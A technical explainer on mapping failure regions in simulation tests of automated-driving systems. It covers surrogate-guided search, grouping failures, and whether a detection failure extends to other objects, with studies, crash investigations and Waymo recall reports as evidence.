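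The engineers refit the model after each run and score the candidates again. If the new results leave B's mean at 0.7 but halve its standard deviation to 0.1, B's score falls to −0.004 and A becomes the next choice. The engineers can stop when every score is negative. Until then, the map has three kinds of area (inside the envelope, outside it and undecided), and each kind may consist of several separate regions. Scoring a candidate doesn't require a run, so a computer can score far more combinations than it could simulate.

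A failure rate suits this model poorly because it has to stay between 0 and 1 and a single run shows only a hit or a miss. It is often better to model the distance at which the car first confirms a track, with the pass threshold at 60 metres. A detection at 62 metres then shows that the car only narrowly passed, which a pass/fail result would hide.

The smoothness assumption fails where the software contains a sharp threshold, such as a rule that switches on above a certain speed. The model then blurs the step over a range of speeds. Small pockets of failure are a greater danger. If the tests around a pocket all succeed and the fitted length scale is wider than the pocket, the model will predict success inside it with a small standard deviation. The straddle rule then gives the pocket low priority, so some runs should test conditions chosen without using the model.

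An accurate surrogate can also make a search worse. *DreamTest* (2026) used a surrogate to choose tests for trained driving agents, with a budget of 50 simulator runs to confirm the predicted failures. For the simulated car DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm searching the surrogate found an average of 36.8 failures, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats of known ones. Using the same surrogate only to rank candidates raised the average number of new failures from 3.8 to 12.2, and the number of groups they fell into from 1.1 to 4.8. The genetic algorithm did better with less accurate surrogates, apparently because their errors helped it move away from the known failures.

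A simpler simulator can serve a similar purpose to a statistical model. *SimFusion* (2026) combines low- and high-fidelity simulations and reports an average of 62 seconds per confirmed failure, including the one-time overhead of its predictor, compared with 99 seconds for testing with a surrogate. These figures measure how fast a method finds failures, but a map also depends on runs where the car succeeds.

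### Exploring, refining and sampling

The straddle rule mixes two aims, reducing uncertainty and staying near the boundary. In Bayesian safety validation, which Robert Moss and colleagues introduced in 2023, the testers pursue three aims separately. They fit a Gaussian process to the passes and failures so far and then choose new runs by three rules:

- To explore, they test where the model is most uncertain.
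- To refine the boundary, they test where the model predicts a change from success to failure.
- To sample failures, they draw points from the predicted failing region, favouring conditions that are common in operation.

Among the invented candidates, exploring would select B or C, which are equally uncertain. A rule based only on closeness to the boundary would select A. A rule for sampling failures would also favour A over B if the fleet met A's conditions a hundred times a year and B's only once, even though B's predicted failure rate is higher.

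The method returns a map of the failing region, the most likely failure, and an estimate of how often the system will fail in operation. The testers give failures less weight in that estimate if they happened in conditions that the search visited more often than they occur in real traffic. Moss and colleagues tried the method on several systems, including a neural network that detects runways for aircraft.

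The separate aims make the search less likely to use all its runs refining one boundary and miss a second failing region. It could still miss one, because exploration relies on the model's uncertainty estimates. Estimating overall risk also requires knowing how common the conditions are. Pale trailers, low sun and dusty lenses may each be easy to count, but cases that combine them are much harder. An error in these frequencies changes the overall estimate and the choice of runs, but not the envelope itself.

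### Turning failures into rules

A map in six dimensions is hard to read, so engineers may prefer a rule such as "sun offset below 15° and contrast below 0.25". A decision tree produces such rules by splitting the tests at a threshold on one condition, then splitting each part again, until the condition space is divided into boxes in which most tests have the same outcome.

NSGA-II-DT, which Ben Abdessalem and colleagues published in 2018, combines decision trees with the genetic algorithm NSGA-II. The algorithm runs a set of tests and scores each on several measures, such as how close the car came to a pedestrian and how fast it was moving. It keeps the worst cases, mixes and alters their conditions to make new tests, and repeats. After a few rounds, the method fits a tree to all the tests so far, finds the boxes that contain most of the failures, and starts new searches from the failures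 in those boxes.

The boxes have sides parallel to the axes, but real boundaries are often slanted or curved. Sorokin and Kerscher (2024) point out in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* that a tree can therefore label areas as failing that contain passing tests or no tests at all. In the earlier glare calculation for the invented trailer, the car misses a trailer with a contrast of 0.25 at offsets below 15°, and one with a contrast of 0.75 only below about 6°. The box "offset below 15° and contrast below 0.75" contains all these misses, but the car detects the trailer in 28% of the box. Several narrow boxes would fit the curve better, but the rule would be longer and would need more tests to support each part.

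Sorokin and Kerscher replaced the tree with a support vector machine, a model that can draw a curved boundary between passes and failures. After each round of genetic search, they fitted the model, ran 30 new tests inside the region where it predicted failure, and started the next round from the best tests so far. On a valet parking system with three conditions, their method found an average of 93 distinct failures, against 69 for NSGA-II-DT and 28 for random search, with a budget of about 1,000 runs. They counted failures as distinct if their outcomes differed enough in distance and speed, so the figures measure the variety of outcomes, not how much of the condition space the failures cover. A curved boundary also doesn't give engineers a sentence to put in a safety analysis.

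Sepehr Sharifi and colleagues use a co-evolutionary method that handles the many dimensions by splitting the search between two populations, one of driving scenarios and one of possible outputs from a learned component, such as a detector. The method pairs members of the two populations and simulates each pair. It scores each member by how close its pairs come to the boundary between safe and hazardous behaviour, then evolves the two populations separately. Because the same pair can be safe in one run and hazardous in another, the method uses the probability of a hazard. In a case study on an automated vehicle, it was more effective than an ordinary genetic algorithm and random search.

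The resulting boundary shows which detector errors the car can tolerate in which traffic, but not which sun angles or fog densities produce those errors. In the invented trailer example, engineers could use such a search to learn how late the car can detect the trailer without having to brake too hard. They would still need to test the detector to learn under which conditions it detects the trailer that late.

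### Does a search for the worst case find the whole region?

Finding bad failures and mapping the failing region are different tasks. In *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) sorted 32 studies by search goal. In most, researchers searched for a first failure, more failures or the most severe ones. Zhou and colleagues, who tested adaptive cruise control, were unusual in searching for critical boundaries.

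Sorokin and colleagues argue that Pareto optimisation, a popular kind of search, is badly suited to mapping. In this method, a test beats another if it is worse for the car on at least one measure and no milder on the rest. The search moves towards the Pareto front, which is the set of tests that no other test beats. With two measures, the front is at most a curve, while the outcomes that count as failures usually fill an area. With m measures, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions and the failing outcomes have m. Sorokin and colleagues argue that the same gap in dimensions exists in the condition space if no condition or measure is redundant, so a search that reaches the front finds only a thin slice of the failing region.

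This argument is about where the search ends up, but the search may find many other failures along the way. In their experiments, Sorokin and colleagues therefore counted every failure that a search found at any stage. They then averaged the distance from each failing point in the full grid of 15,625 runs to the nearest failure the search had found. Missing a separate failing region raises this average. In their illustration with two failing regions, finding a few failures in each gave an average distance of 0.163, finding many in only one gave 0.237, and finding many in both gave 0.084.

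Sorokin and colleagues ran each search ten times, with 2,000 runs on the valet parking system each time. The share of the grid that failed ranged from 0.4% under their strictest failure criterion to 3.6% under their loosest.

| Search | Average distance, loosest criterion | Average distance, strictest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.073 | 0.272 |
| OMOPSO (particle swarm) | 0.106 | 0.451 |
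| NSGA-II with added diversity | 0.153 | 0.313 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.438 |

Under the loosest criterion, one run of NSGA-II found 429 failures that were bunched together, while one run of random search found 89 that were spread over the region. NSGA-II did better when it was changed to reward tests that differed from earlier ones and to replace the weakest tests with random new ones, but it still did worse than random search. Under the strictest criterion, random search still had the best (lowest) average, but its lead over either version of NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant. Results were similar for a classifier of handwritten digits, with random search ahead under every criterion.

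Random search did well partly because the failing region was large enough to hit by accident. If a region takes up a tenth of each axis, then with three conditions it fills a thousandth of the space, and 2,000 random runs will hit it about twice on average. With six conditions it fills a millionth, and the chance of even one hit is about 0.2%. The experiments therefore support using random search to map a fairly large region in a few dimensions, but they provide little evidence about how well it maps a small region in many dimensions.

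Other studies have found that guided searches produce more varied failures than random ones. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), a genetic algorithm found twice as many collisions in Baidu's Apollo driving software as random testing did, and the failures were further apart on average. But average distance is a poor measure of coverage. If a failing region runs from 0 to 10 along one axis, failures split equally between the two ends are about 5 apart on average. Failures spread evenly along the whole range cover the region far better, but are only about 3.3 apart on average.

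Recent comparisons count how many groups of similar failures each method reaches. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) found that guided search and random testing performed about equally when models answered questions about a scene, but guided search reached up to 3.6 times as many groups when models described it. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a search with added diversity and random sampling both reached an average of 78% of groups, but the search found many more failures. On one application, random sampling reached 65% of the groups and the guided search reached 50%. These results don't contradict those on the parking system, because the systems tested here process language as well as images, and a search can reach every group while leaving most of each one unexplored.

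A Pareto search is a good choice when testers want to see the trade-off itself. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combined disturbances that harm a system's performance most while altering its input least. On a task with many such trade-offs, it recovered them faster than random search, scoring 0.704 against 0.510 on a scale that rewards early discovery. For the invented car, such a search could find the smallest amount of lens dust that makes the car miss a trailer at each sun offset, which would give testers one useful edge of the envelope.

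To map the rest, engineers can use a guided search to find failures and then switch to another method. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) mentions a two-phase search by Goss and Akbaş that explores the space broadly and then concentrates on the areas around failures. After a crash, engineers already have one failure, so they can start level-set estimation around it immediately and reserve some runs for random conditions elsewhere, in case there are other failing regions.

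### When two misses are the same failure

A failure envelope may consist of several separate regions. Suppose the invented car misses the pale trailer in clear air with the sun 5° from the camera's direction, and misses it again in fog with the sun 45° away. Engineers then have to decide whether this is one failure or two, which depends on what makes two failures the same.

If failures are classified by symptom, the glare miss and the fog miss are the same failure, because in both runs the car has no confirmed track by 60 metres. This matches the definition of the envelope and is the right test for counting how often the car will miss trailers. But it gives little help with repairs, because it would also group these misses with one in perfect light caused by a computer fault that delayed the camera's images.

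Another test is whether an unbroken path of failures connects the two misses. To apply it here, we assume that fog reduces the trailer's contrast by a fixed share per metre, that the earlier glare formula still holds, and that the car misses the trailer whenever the remaining contrast is below 0.15. The fog in the example leaves 58% of the contrast at 60 metres, and fog half as dense leaves 76%.

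| Sun offset | Contrast left by the fog | Contrast in the image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 100% | 0.036 | Missed |
| 25° | 76% | 0.154 | Detected |
| 45° | 58% | 0.136 | Missed |
| 5° | 58% | 0.021 | Missed |
| 25° | 58% | 0.117 | Missed |

Two misses can belong to one connected region even if the car detects the trailer somewhere on the straight line between them. Suppose the car misses the trailer in clear air with the sun at 5° and in fog with the sun at 45°, but detects it halfway between these conditions. Engineers could instead add the fog while the sun stays at 5°, then move the sun to 45° in the fog. If the car misses the trailer all along this route, the two misses are connected. To prove that two regions are separate, engineers would have to show that successes completely surround one of them.

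Whether two failure regions connect also depends on the choice of axes. Tests without fog, or without a low sun in fog, would never reveal the connecting route. Adding an axis for a condition previously held fixed may join two regions, but it can't split a connected one, because all the old paths still exist. A lower level t can likewise join regions that are separate at a higher one. By contrast, Sadeghi and colleagues report that the planner failures they constructed are isolated in the planner's input space. If connection were the only test, many of these might count as separate failures even where the planner made the same mistake.

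Engineers can instead compare what happened inside the software during each run. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues did this in *Dynasto* (2026) for collisions between two vehicles on a simulated highway. They turned each run into a sequence of events, such as a lane change or hard braking, and linked each sequence to the ones most similar to it. The Leiden algorithm then divided the resulting network into groups with many links within them and few between them. This reduced about 200 failures to about 12 patterns for each of the two driving systems they tested.

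For the invented car, the events would come from the detector and the tracker. The log might show that in glare the detector finds the trailer in some images but never in three in a row, so the tracker doesn't confirm it. In fog, the log might show that the detector finds nothing until the trailer is 40 metres away. The two misses would then fall into different groups, although the path test joined them. If the log recorded only when the tracker confirmed the trailer, the misses would look alike. The number of groups also depends on the algorithm's settings. *DreamTest* therefore reports its results for every number of groups from 2 to 40, so readers can see whether a comparison holds for all of them.

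The last test is whether one repair removes both failures. A lens coating that scatters less light might remove the glare miss but not the fog miss, which would make them separate failures. Retraining the detector on low-contrast images might remove both, in which case they would count as a single failure. A radar that could trigger the brakes on its own might also remove both, along with the miss caused by delayed images, but that wouldn't show that all three had the same cause. The test is informative only if the repair acts on one mechanism and the engineers rerun the original conditions often enough to know that the failures are gone.

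Engineers get this evidence only after a repair, so they need one of the other tests to decide what to repair. Comparing the software's internal events is usually the best guide because it can show whether the detector or the tracker lost the trailer. When this comparison separates two misses that the path test joins, as with the glare and the fog here, engineers should next test low sun and fog together. The logs from those runs would show whether one pattern gradually replaces the other or both occur together.

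## Why a failure affects other objects or only one

After the invented car misses the pale trailer, engineers need to know whether it would also miss a white van, a cyclist or a horse-box in the same place and light. A failure is object-specific if it disappears when the engineers swap the object and change nothing else. Which objects share a failure depends on where in the car's processing the error arises. A camera's output depends on an object's brightness and size but not its label, whereas a planner may use only the label and position in the object list.

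The table gives an invented cause at each stage and the predictions that follow from it.

| Where the error arises | What goes wrong with the trailer | Should also fail | Should not fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Glare removes the difference between trailer and sky | Objects of the same brightness, and the same size or smaller, against the same sky | The same trailer in much darker paint |
| Learned features | The detector relies on visible wheels, and side panels hide them | Other vehicles with hidden wheels, at any brightness | An equally pale trailer with visible wheels |
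| Class | The training images contained few trailers, and none in low sun | Other rare types in low sun | Common types with the same contrast |
| Tracking or planning | The software labels the trailer an overhead sign and does not brake | Anything that gets the same label | Anything with another label, even if it is harder to see |

### When the camera loses the light

If glare makes the trailer's side and the sky equally bright in the image, a bus or billboard of the same brightness will also blend into the sky. Engineers can check for this by comparing the recorded pixel values on both sides of an edge. If the values are identical, no software can recover the edge from that image, but if they differ, the camera recorded a difference that the detector failed to use.

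Larger objects can be detected at lower contrast because they cover more pixels, and averaging over N pixels reduces random noise to 1/√N of its level in one pixel. The side of a trailer 13.6 metres long and 2.7 metres high covers about 43 times as much of the image as a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide at the same distance. If noise were the only limit, the pedestrian would need between six and seven times as much contrast to be detected as easily. Detectors don't average perfectly over whole objects, so the true ratio may be smaller. If the sensor misses a trailer, engineers should expect it to miss smaller objects of the same contrast, but a sensor that misses a pedestrian may still detect trailers.

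The Williston crash showed how hard it is to establish that more contrast would have prevented a miss. Even when more contrast would have prevented one, the car will miss every object of that size with as little contrast only if it needs the same contrast to detect all of them. That assumption is doubtful because detectors can also use shape, shadow, motion and context.

The car might detect a trailer but miss a pale billboard of the same size and contrast, because the trailer has other cues. If the sun is 5° high and directly behind the trailer, a trailer 4.1 metres tall casts a shadow that reaches about 47 metres towards the car. The shadow may stand out on the road even where the trailer's side does not stand out against the sky. The trailer's ends also move across the trees behind it, and the cab in front makes a trailer likely. The billboard may cast a similar shadow, but it has no moving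 ends or cab.

This objection has a limit, because the detector also detects shadows, wheels and moving edges through differences in brightness. If the glare covers them too, the premise is nearly true. The argument is therefore strongest when very little of the scene is visible in the image.

High contrast doesn't guarantee detection either. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards a dummy on a crosswalk at night, varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. The Honda CR-V slowed for black clothing when the street was lit, but it never slowed for a reflective jacket or for black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The Mazda CX-5 cut its speed by an average of 84% for black clothing under the brightest lighting but didn't slow for the strips. The Subaru Forester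 avoided the dummy in all but one of 53 trials.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate pieces instead of a person. If so, the error comes from learned features, and more light would not fix it. However, they recorded braking rather than what the cameras detected, and ran at most three trials per condition. Later tests also found large differences between systems. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the American motoring organisation AAA found in 2025 that high-visibility clothing improved some systems' performance at night but made others fail to detect the pedestrian at all.

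### Cues that the detector has learned

A neural network learns from labelled images which visual patterns go with which objects. If nearly all the trucks in those images show wheels and a cab, the network may come to depend on those features and may fail to recognize a truck in any light when they aren't visible.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in familiar and unfamiliar positions against a plain background. They mainly tested Inception-v3, an image classifier, which labels a whole image without searching it for objects. It chose the right label for 83% of the images showing 36 ordinary views of each object. When Alcorn and colleagues placed and rotated the objects at random, it labeled the median object correctly in 3.09% of images.

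The random poses included upside-down buses and distant objects, so the 3.09% makes the problem look worse than it is in ordinary driving. Small turns are more relevant. When the network had labelled a pose correctly, turning the object about 10° around its vertical axis was typically enough to cause an error, although the starting pose may not have been upright.

In 83% of the sampled poses, the network mislabelled all 15 four-wheeled vehicles. Some overlap between their errors is inevitable when almost every pose fails. If each vehicle failed independently in 96.9% of poses, all 15 would fail together in about 62% of them. The higher observed rate suggests that the vehicles shared missing cues, but the comparison is rough because the 96.9% and 83% figures may come from different samples of poses.

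Alcorn and colleagues also rendered each object in bright, medium and dark light, and the median difference in accuracy between light levels was at most 2.29 percentage points. They concluded that changes in lighting would not remove the problem with poses. But accuracy was already near zero and had little room to fall, so the result doesn't show that light is unimportant in ordinary poses.

AlexNet and ResNet-50, classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3, mislabelled 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection, mislabelled 75.5% of those poses for the 13 objects that both collections covered.

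These figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses, so almost any selection of poses would have seemed to transfer to it. Only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's had the same wrong label that Inception-v3 gave. Whether a failure counts as recurring in another network therefore depends on whether the criterion is any wrong label or the same wrong label.

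Retraining AlexNet with misclassified poses of the 30 objects cut its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Similarly, if the invented car's maker retrained the detector on images of the crashed trailer, the detector might pass a retest with that trailer and still fail with a different one.

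*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that people recognised objects in unusual poses well, but newer image networks and most of the vision-language models tested did not. (A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text.) Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, but Gemini 1.5 did very well, so not all large models have this weakness.

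Orientation errors persisted in three vision-language models that *Ultimate3D* (2026) retrained specifically on the relation between camera and object, using images of 100 kinds of object. All three failed on some of the same images. One model confused front and back on objects that look similar from both ends, and answered "left" for some views from behind and to the left. The paper selected these failures and gives no rate for them, but an error of this kind could lead a planner to expect a vehicle to move in the wrong direction.

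*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) finds that current models systematically misclassify objects shown in combinations that are unusual in images, and that most name the colour of such objects correctly only about 30% of the time. A detector that relies on the same associations could fail on an object in an unexpected colour or setting, even with excellent contrast. Production cars may not use models of this type, so the result doesn't show that a car's detector has this weakness, but it is a reason to test for it.

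### Combinations that were missing from training

A network may have been trained on an object and on a viewpoint, but never on that object from that viewpoint. At Williston, the camera's chip relied on images of vehicles' rear ends. A detector trained on vans from every side, but on trailers only from behind, might not recognise the side of a trailer.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) built a test for this question in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. Their main collection has 15,000 photorealistic images of five car models, each seen from five ranges of angles, which makes 25 combinations. They withheld five combinations, with each model and each range of angles appearing exactly once among them. They then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining 20 combinations to name both the model and the angle. They kept the total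 number of images the same, so networks trained on more combinations had fewer images of each.

Networks trained on more combinations of model and angle did substantially better on the withheld combinations and somewhat worse on those they had seen. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. Using separate networks for model and angle also gave much better results on withheld combinations than using one network for both, although the shared network was as good or slightly better on familiar combinations. A maker who tested only familiar combinations might therefore choose the design that does worse on new ones.

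Their main score is the geometric mean of model accuracy and angle accuracy. Neither accuracy rose consistently on its own, so the evidence that more combinations help a network recognise the object itself is weaker than this score suggests.

Madan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the networks' individual units, or artificial neurons. A unit is useful for recognising trailers from new angles if it responds mainly to trailers and responds about equally from every angle. For each unit tied to a category, they calculated

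S = (a − b)/(a + b) and I = 1 − (highest − lowest),

where a is the unit's average activity for its preferred category, b is its average for the others, and the highest and lowest are its activities for the preferred category across viewpoints. Their specialisation score is √(S·I). With a at 0.8 and b at 0.2, S is 0.6. If the activity runs from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints, the score is 0.69, and if it runs from 0.3 to 1.0, the score is 0.42. Typical scores rose along with accuracy on the withheld combinations. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a wider range of training images could have caused both.

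Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested the effects of the variety and number of training images separately in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* In one of their settings, two properties had four values each, such as four colours and four shapes, and the network was trained on 8 of the 16 combinations, two for each value. Adding images of the same combinations did not improve results on the unseen ones, but adding new values and combinations did.

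With enough variety, the networks represented an object as a sum of parts, so that the code for a pale trailer was roughly the code for "pale" plus the code for "trailer". The missing combination then follows from three known ones:

pale trailer = pale van − dark van + dark trailer.

Uselis and colleagues proved that, with such a structure, two combinations per value are enough for perfect results on all other combinations. They found this structure only partly present in the large pretrained networks DINO and CLIP, which did better than chance on unseen combinations but made errors. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models and concluded that general-purpose designs lack the built-in assumptions this task requires.

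A gap of this kind would make the invented car's failure narrow. The car could miss pale trailers from the side but detect dark trailers from the side, pale trailers from behind and pale vans from every angle. If a test changed only the colour, only the angle or only the type of vehicle, the car would detect the vehicle, and each test might seem to identify the sole cause.

### Rare types and the tolerance they lack

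Dim light changes images of cars and horse-boxes in much the same way. A network that has learned to allow for dim light when recognising cars could in principle do the same for horse-boxes, even if it has seen few of them. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens.

They used pictures of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. They made three versions of this dataset, one with the characters rotated, one with the background brightness changed, and one with the strokes thickened or thinned. They applied these changes randomly and equally to all classes, and no change turned one character into another. They repeated this with 30 different orderings of the classes so that the same characters weren't always rare.

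To measure tolerance, they compared the probabilities p that a network gave to the possible labels for an image with the probabilities p′ it gave after a change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p · ln(p / p′),

where the sum runs over all labels. A perfectly tolerant network scores zero. If a network gives "trailer" 90% and "sign" 10%, and darkening the image changes these to 88% and 12%, D is 0.002. If the change is to 50% each, D is 0.37.

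The network tolerated all three kinds of change less well in smaller classes. Zhou and colleagues then gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only how many altered copies the network saw, and the pattern remained. The network therefore tolerated changes poorly in rare classes mainly because it had seen few variations of them. Showing the rare examples more often during training helped but did not close the gap, because repetition adds no new backgrounds or angles.

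They also tested photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with between 5 and 1,907 training images per kind. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 68.9%, counting each kind of sign equally, and a schedule that showed rare signs more often gave 64.5%. They then trained a second network to imitate the variation in light, colour and background across all the signs, and used it to make new versions of the rare ones. Using these new images with the same schedule raised accuracy to 75.2%. The method did not improve accuracy on a collection of 8,142 species, so the repair may not work for every set of objects.

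If the invented failure arises in this way, a car with the same contrast as the trailer should be detected, and other rare vehicles should be at risk of being missed even if they look nothing like a trailer. These vehicles may be missed under different conditions. A horse-box whose few training images happened to include a sunset might be detected at sun offsets where the trailer is missed. A vehicle may also be rare within a common label. A collection with plenty of "trucks" may contain hardly any pale trailers seen from the side. Zhou and colleagues mention this kind of imbalance but did not test it.

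More recent networks still show large differences between classes. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares general-purpose vision networks on objects seen from new angles. DINOv3 generally did best, but at the most extreme angles it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands. The paper suggests that very thin parts make an object sensitive to viewpoint. A network's weakness on one class may therefore come from the objects' shape, in which case more training images might not fix it.

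*DASH* (2025) shows an object detector that missed plush mice and coloured eggs, and that apparently did not count trucks or vans as cars. The errors on trucks and vans differ in kind from the missed eggs, because a detector trained with separate labels for trucks and cars should not label a truck as a car. Before engineers decide that a failure affects a class, they need to know which objects the training labels included in that class.

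### Seen but discounted

A car can detect an object and still fail to avoid it, because later software gives it the wrong path or treats it as harmless. In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing the label of the woman pushing a bicycle and discarding the record of her movement. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the rules that made this so harmful:

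- A vehicle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane.
- An object labelled "other" got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from the person's measured speed if the label stayed the same.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it labelled her "other", treated her as stationary, and planned to pass on her right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked.

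The objects most at risk from these rules are those that cross the road and don't keep one label. These could include a person with a pram, a wheelchair user or someone carrying a large box. Dark clothing would matter much less than in a camera failure, because radar and lidar detected the woman first. Daylight might still have helped, since the software combined data from three kinds of sensor to choose a label, and a clearer camera image could have made the label steadier.

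It is less clear whether a person without a bicycle would have been safe. Under the last rule, a steady "pedestrian" label could have produced the right path. But the NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which suggests anyone crossing there was at risk. Test runs with a pedestrian and no bicycle would have shown which description fits the software better.

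Uber's group later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes. This change should help with every object whose label keeps changing. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That result is for the crash Uber was trying to prevent, and it doesn't show how the software would respond to a person with a pram.

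### What a recall counts as the same kind of object

A recall notice has to describe the affected objects by some property they share. If that property has nothing to do with the cause of the failure, the notice will describe the wrong group of objects.

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Waymo recalled the software and map on 672 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it describes the risk as a collision with a "pole or pole-like permanent object" when four conditions hold together:

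- the object stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception software had given the object a low "damage score";
- the object lay in the car's intended path, for example while pulling over;
- nothing near the pole would have made the car steer clear anyway.

The phrase groups objects by shape and permanence, but the damage score was also part of the cause. The filing doesn't define the score, which presumably estimated the harm from hitting an object. A score also implies that the software had detected the object. The software might also fail to avoid a tree trunk or concrete block with a low score, but it should avoid a pole with a high score. Since Waymo did not publish which objects received low scores, outsiders can't tell whether "pole-like" is too narrow or too broad. NHTSA (2024) shortened the description to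 a failure to avoid "a pole or similar object" and left out all four conditions.

One pole can also trigger the failure when an identical pole does not. The car might avoid a pole beside a rubbish bin because it steers around the bin. The blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) guesses that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble and that the danger came from pulling over where a pole stood. If that is right, engineers who swapped the pole for other objects but kept the car in the middle of the alley would have found no failures.

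Waymo's two repairs would protect different sets of objects. A hard edge on the map should keep the car away from anything behind it, but only where the map has been corrected. The software update covers poles wherever they stand. The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (2024) describes the update as a higher damage score for telephone poles. If that was the whole change, the car could still hit other hard objects with low scores wherever the map lacked an edge.

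The following year, Waymo recalled earlier software on 1,212 vehicles after collisions with "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers". According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the regulator had cited seven such collisions and Waymo reported nine more, all without injury. These objects all serve to close a road, but a hanging chain looks little like a solid gate in an image. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object or how it responded, without specifying which.

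If the software failed to detect the chain, the chain's thinness is a likely reason. The software should then also miss ropes and cables, even those that don't close a road, but should detect a solid gate. If it detected the chain but responded wrongly, perhaps because it judged barriers to be passable, the failure would affect both chains and gates but might not affect a rope strung between trees. The notice may also combine two unrelated failures that happen to involve barriers. Waymo says its new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, but without separate results for chains and gates, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

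Waymo's later recalls include clearer cases in which the car detected a hazard correctly but responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for school buses but set off again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Making the bus or the water easier to see would not fix either fault.

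NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on a June 2026 recall, also does not establish which stage failed. It states that cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. A recognition failure would put zones with unusual cones, signs or layouts at risk, whereas wrong priorities would put even an ordinary zone at risk whenever another hazard is nearby.

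## Testing whether other objects are affected

To learn whether a low-sun failure affects one trailer or many, engineers have to vary the object and the light in the same set of tests. In a crossed design, they test every object under every lighting condition, with several runs of each combination. The table gives invented results for two trailers, with the road, background and car's speed held constant.

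| Share of runs in which the car misses the trailer | Low sun | High sun | Added by low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale trailer | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| Dark trailer | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

Low sun adds 75 percentage points to the failure rate for the pale trailer and 5 for the dark one. The difference between these increases, 70 points, is the interaction. It measures how specific the low-sun failure is to the pale trailer. If low sun raised the failure rate by 75 points for both trailers, the interaction would be zero and its effect would not depend on which trailer was present.

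The engineers need results for both trailers in both low and high sun. If they tested only in low sun, they would find that the car misses the pale trailer far more often than the dark one, but that could be because it misses the pale trailer in any light. If they tested only the pale trailer, they could not tell whether low sun makes the car miss every vehicle.

An interaction is expensive to measure because the errors of all four cells add up. With n runs in each cell, its standard error is

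√( Σ p(1 − p) / n ),

where the sum runs over the four failure rates. Twenty runs per cell give a standard error of 13 points, so the 95% interval for the interaction extends from about 44 to 96 points. Narrowing it to 10 points either side would take about 133 runs per cell, or 115 hours of simulation at 13 minutes per run.

The size of the interaction also depends on which sun offsets the engineers choose. Suppose the pale trailer's failure rate follows the earlier invented curve, with its half-point at 15°, and a second trailer's curve has the same shape but a half-point at 11°. At 5° the car misses both trailers in at least 95% of runs, and at 25° it misses both in less than 1%, so a test at those two offsets gives an interaction of under 4 points. At 13° it misses the pale trailer in 73% of runs and the second one in 27%, so a test at 13° and 25° gives an interaction of 46 points. If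 engineers test several offsets, they can fit a curve for each object and report that the second trailer's boundary is four degrees closer to the sun, which is more useful than calling it affected or unaffected.

### Counting runs as objects

If the engineers make 1,000 low-sun runs at the pale trailer and the car fails to detect it in 800, they know the failure rate for that trailer to within about 2.5 points, but they know very little about other pale trailers, which may have different paint, side panels or lettering. These runs sample only one trailer, and treating them as evidence about 1,000 trailers is probably the most common error in this kind of testing.

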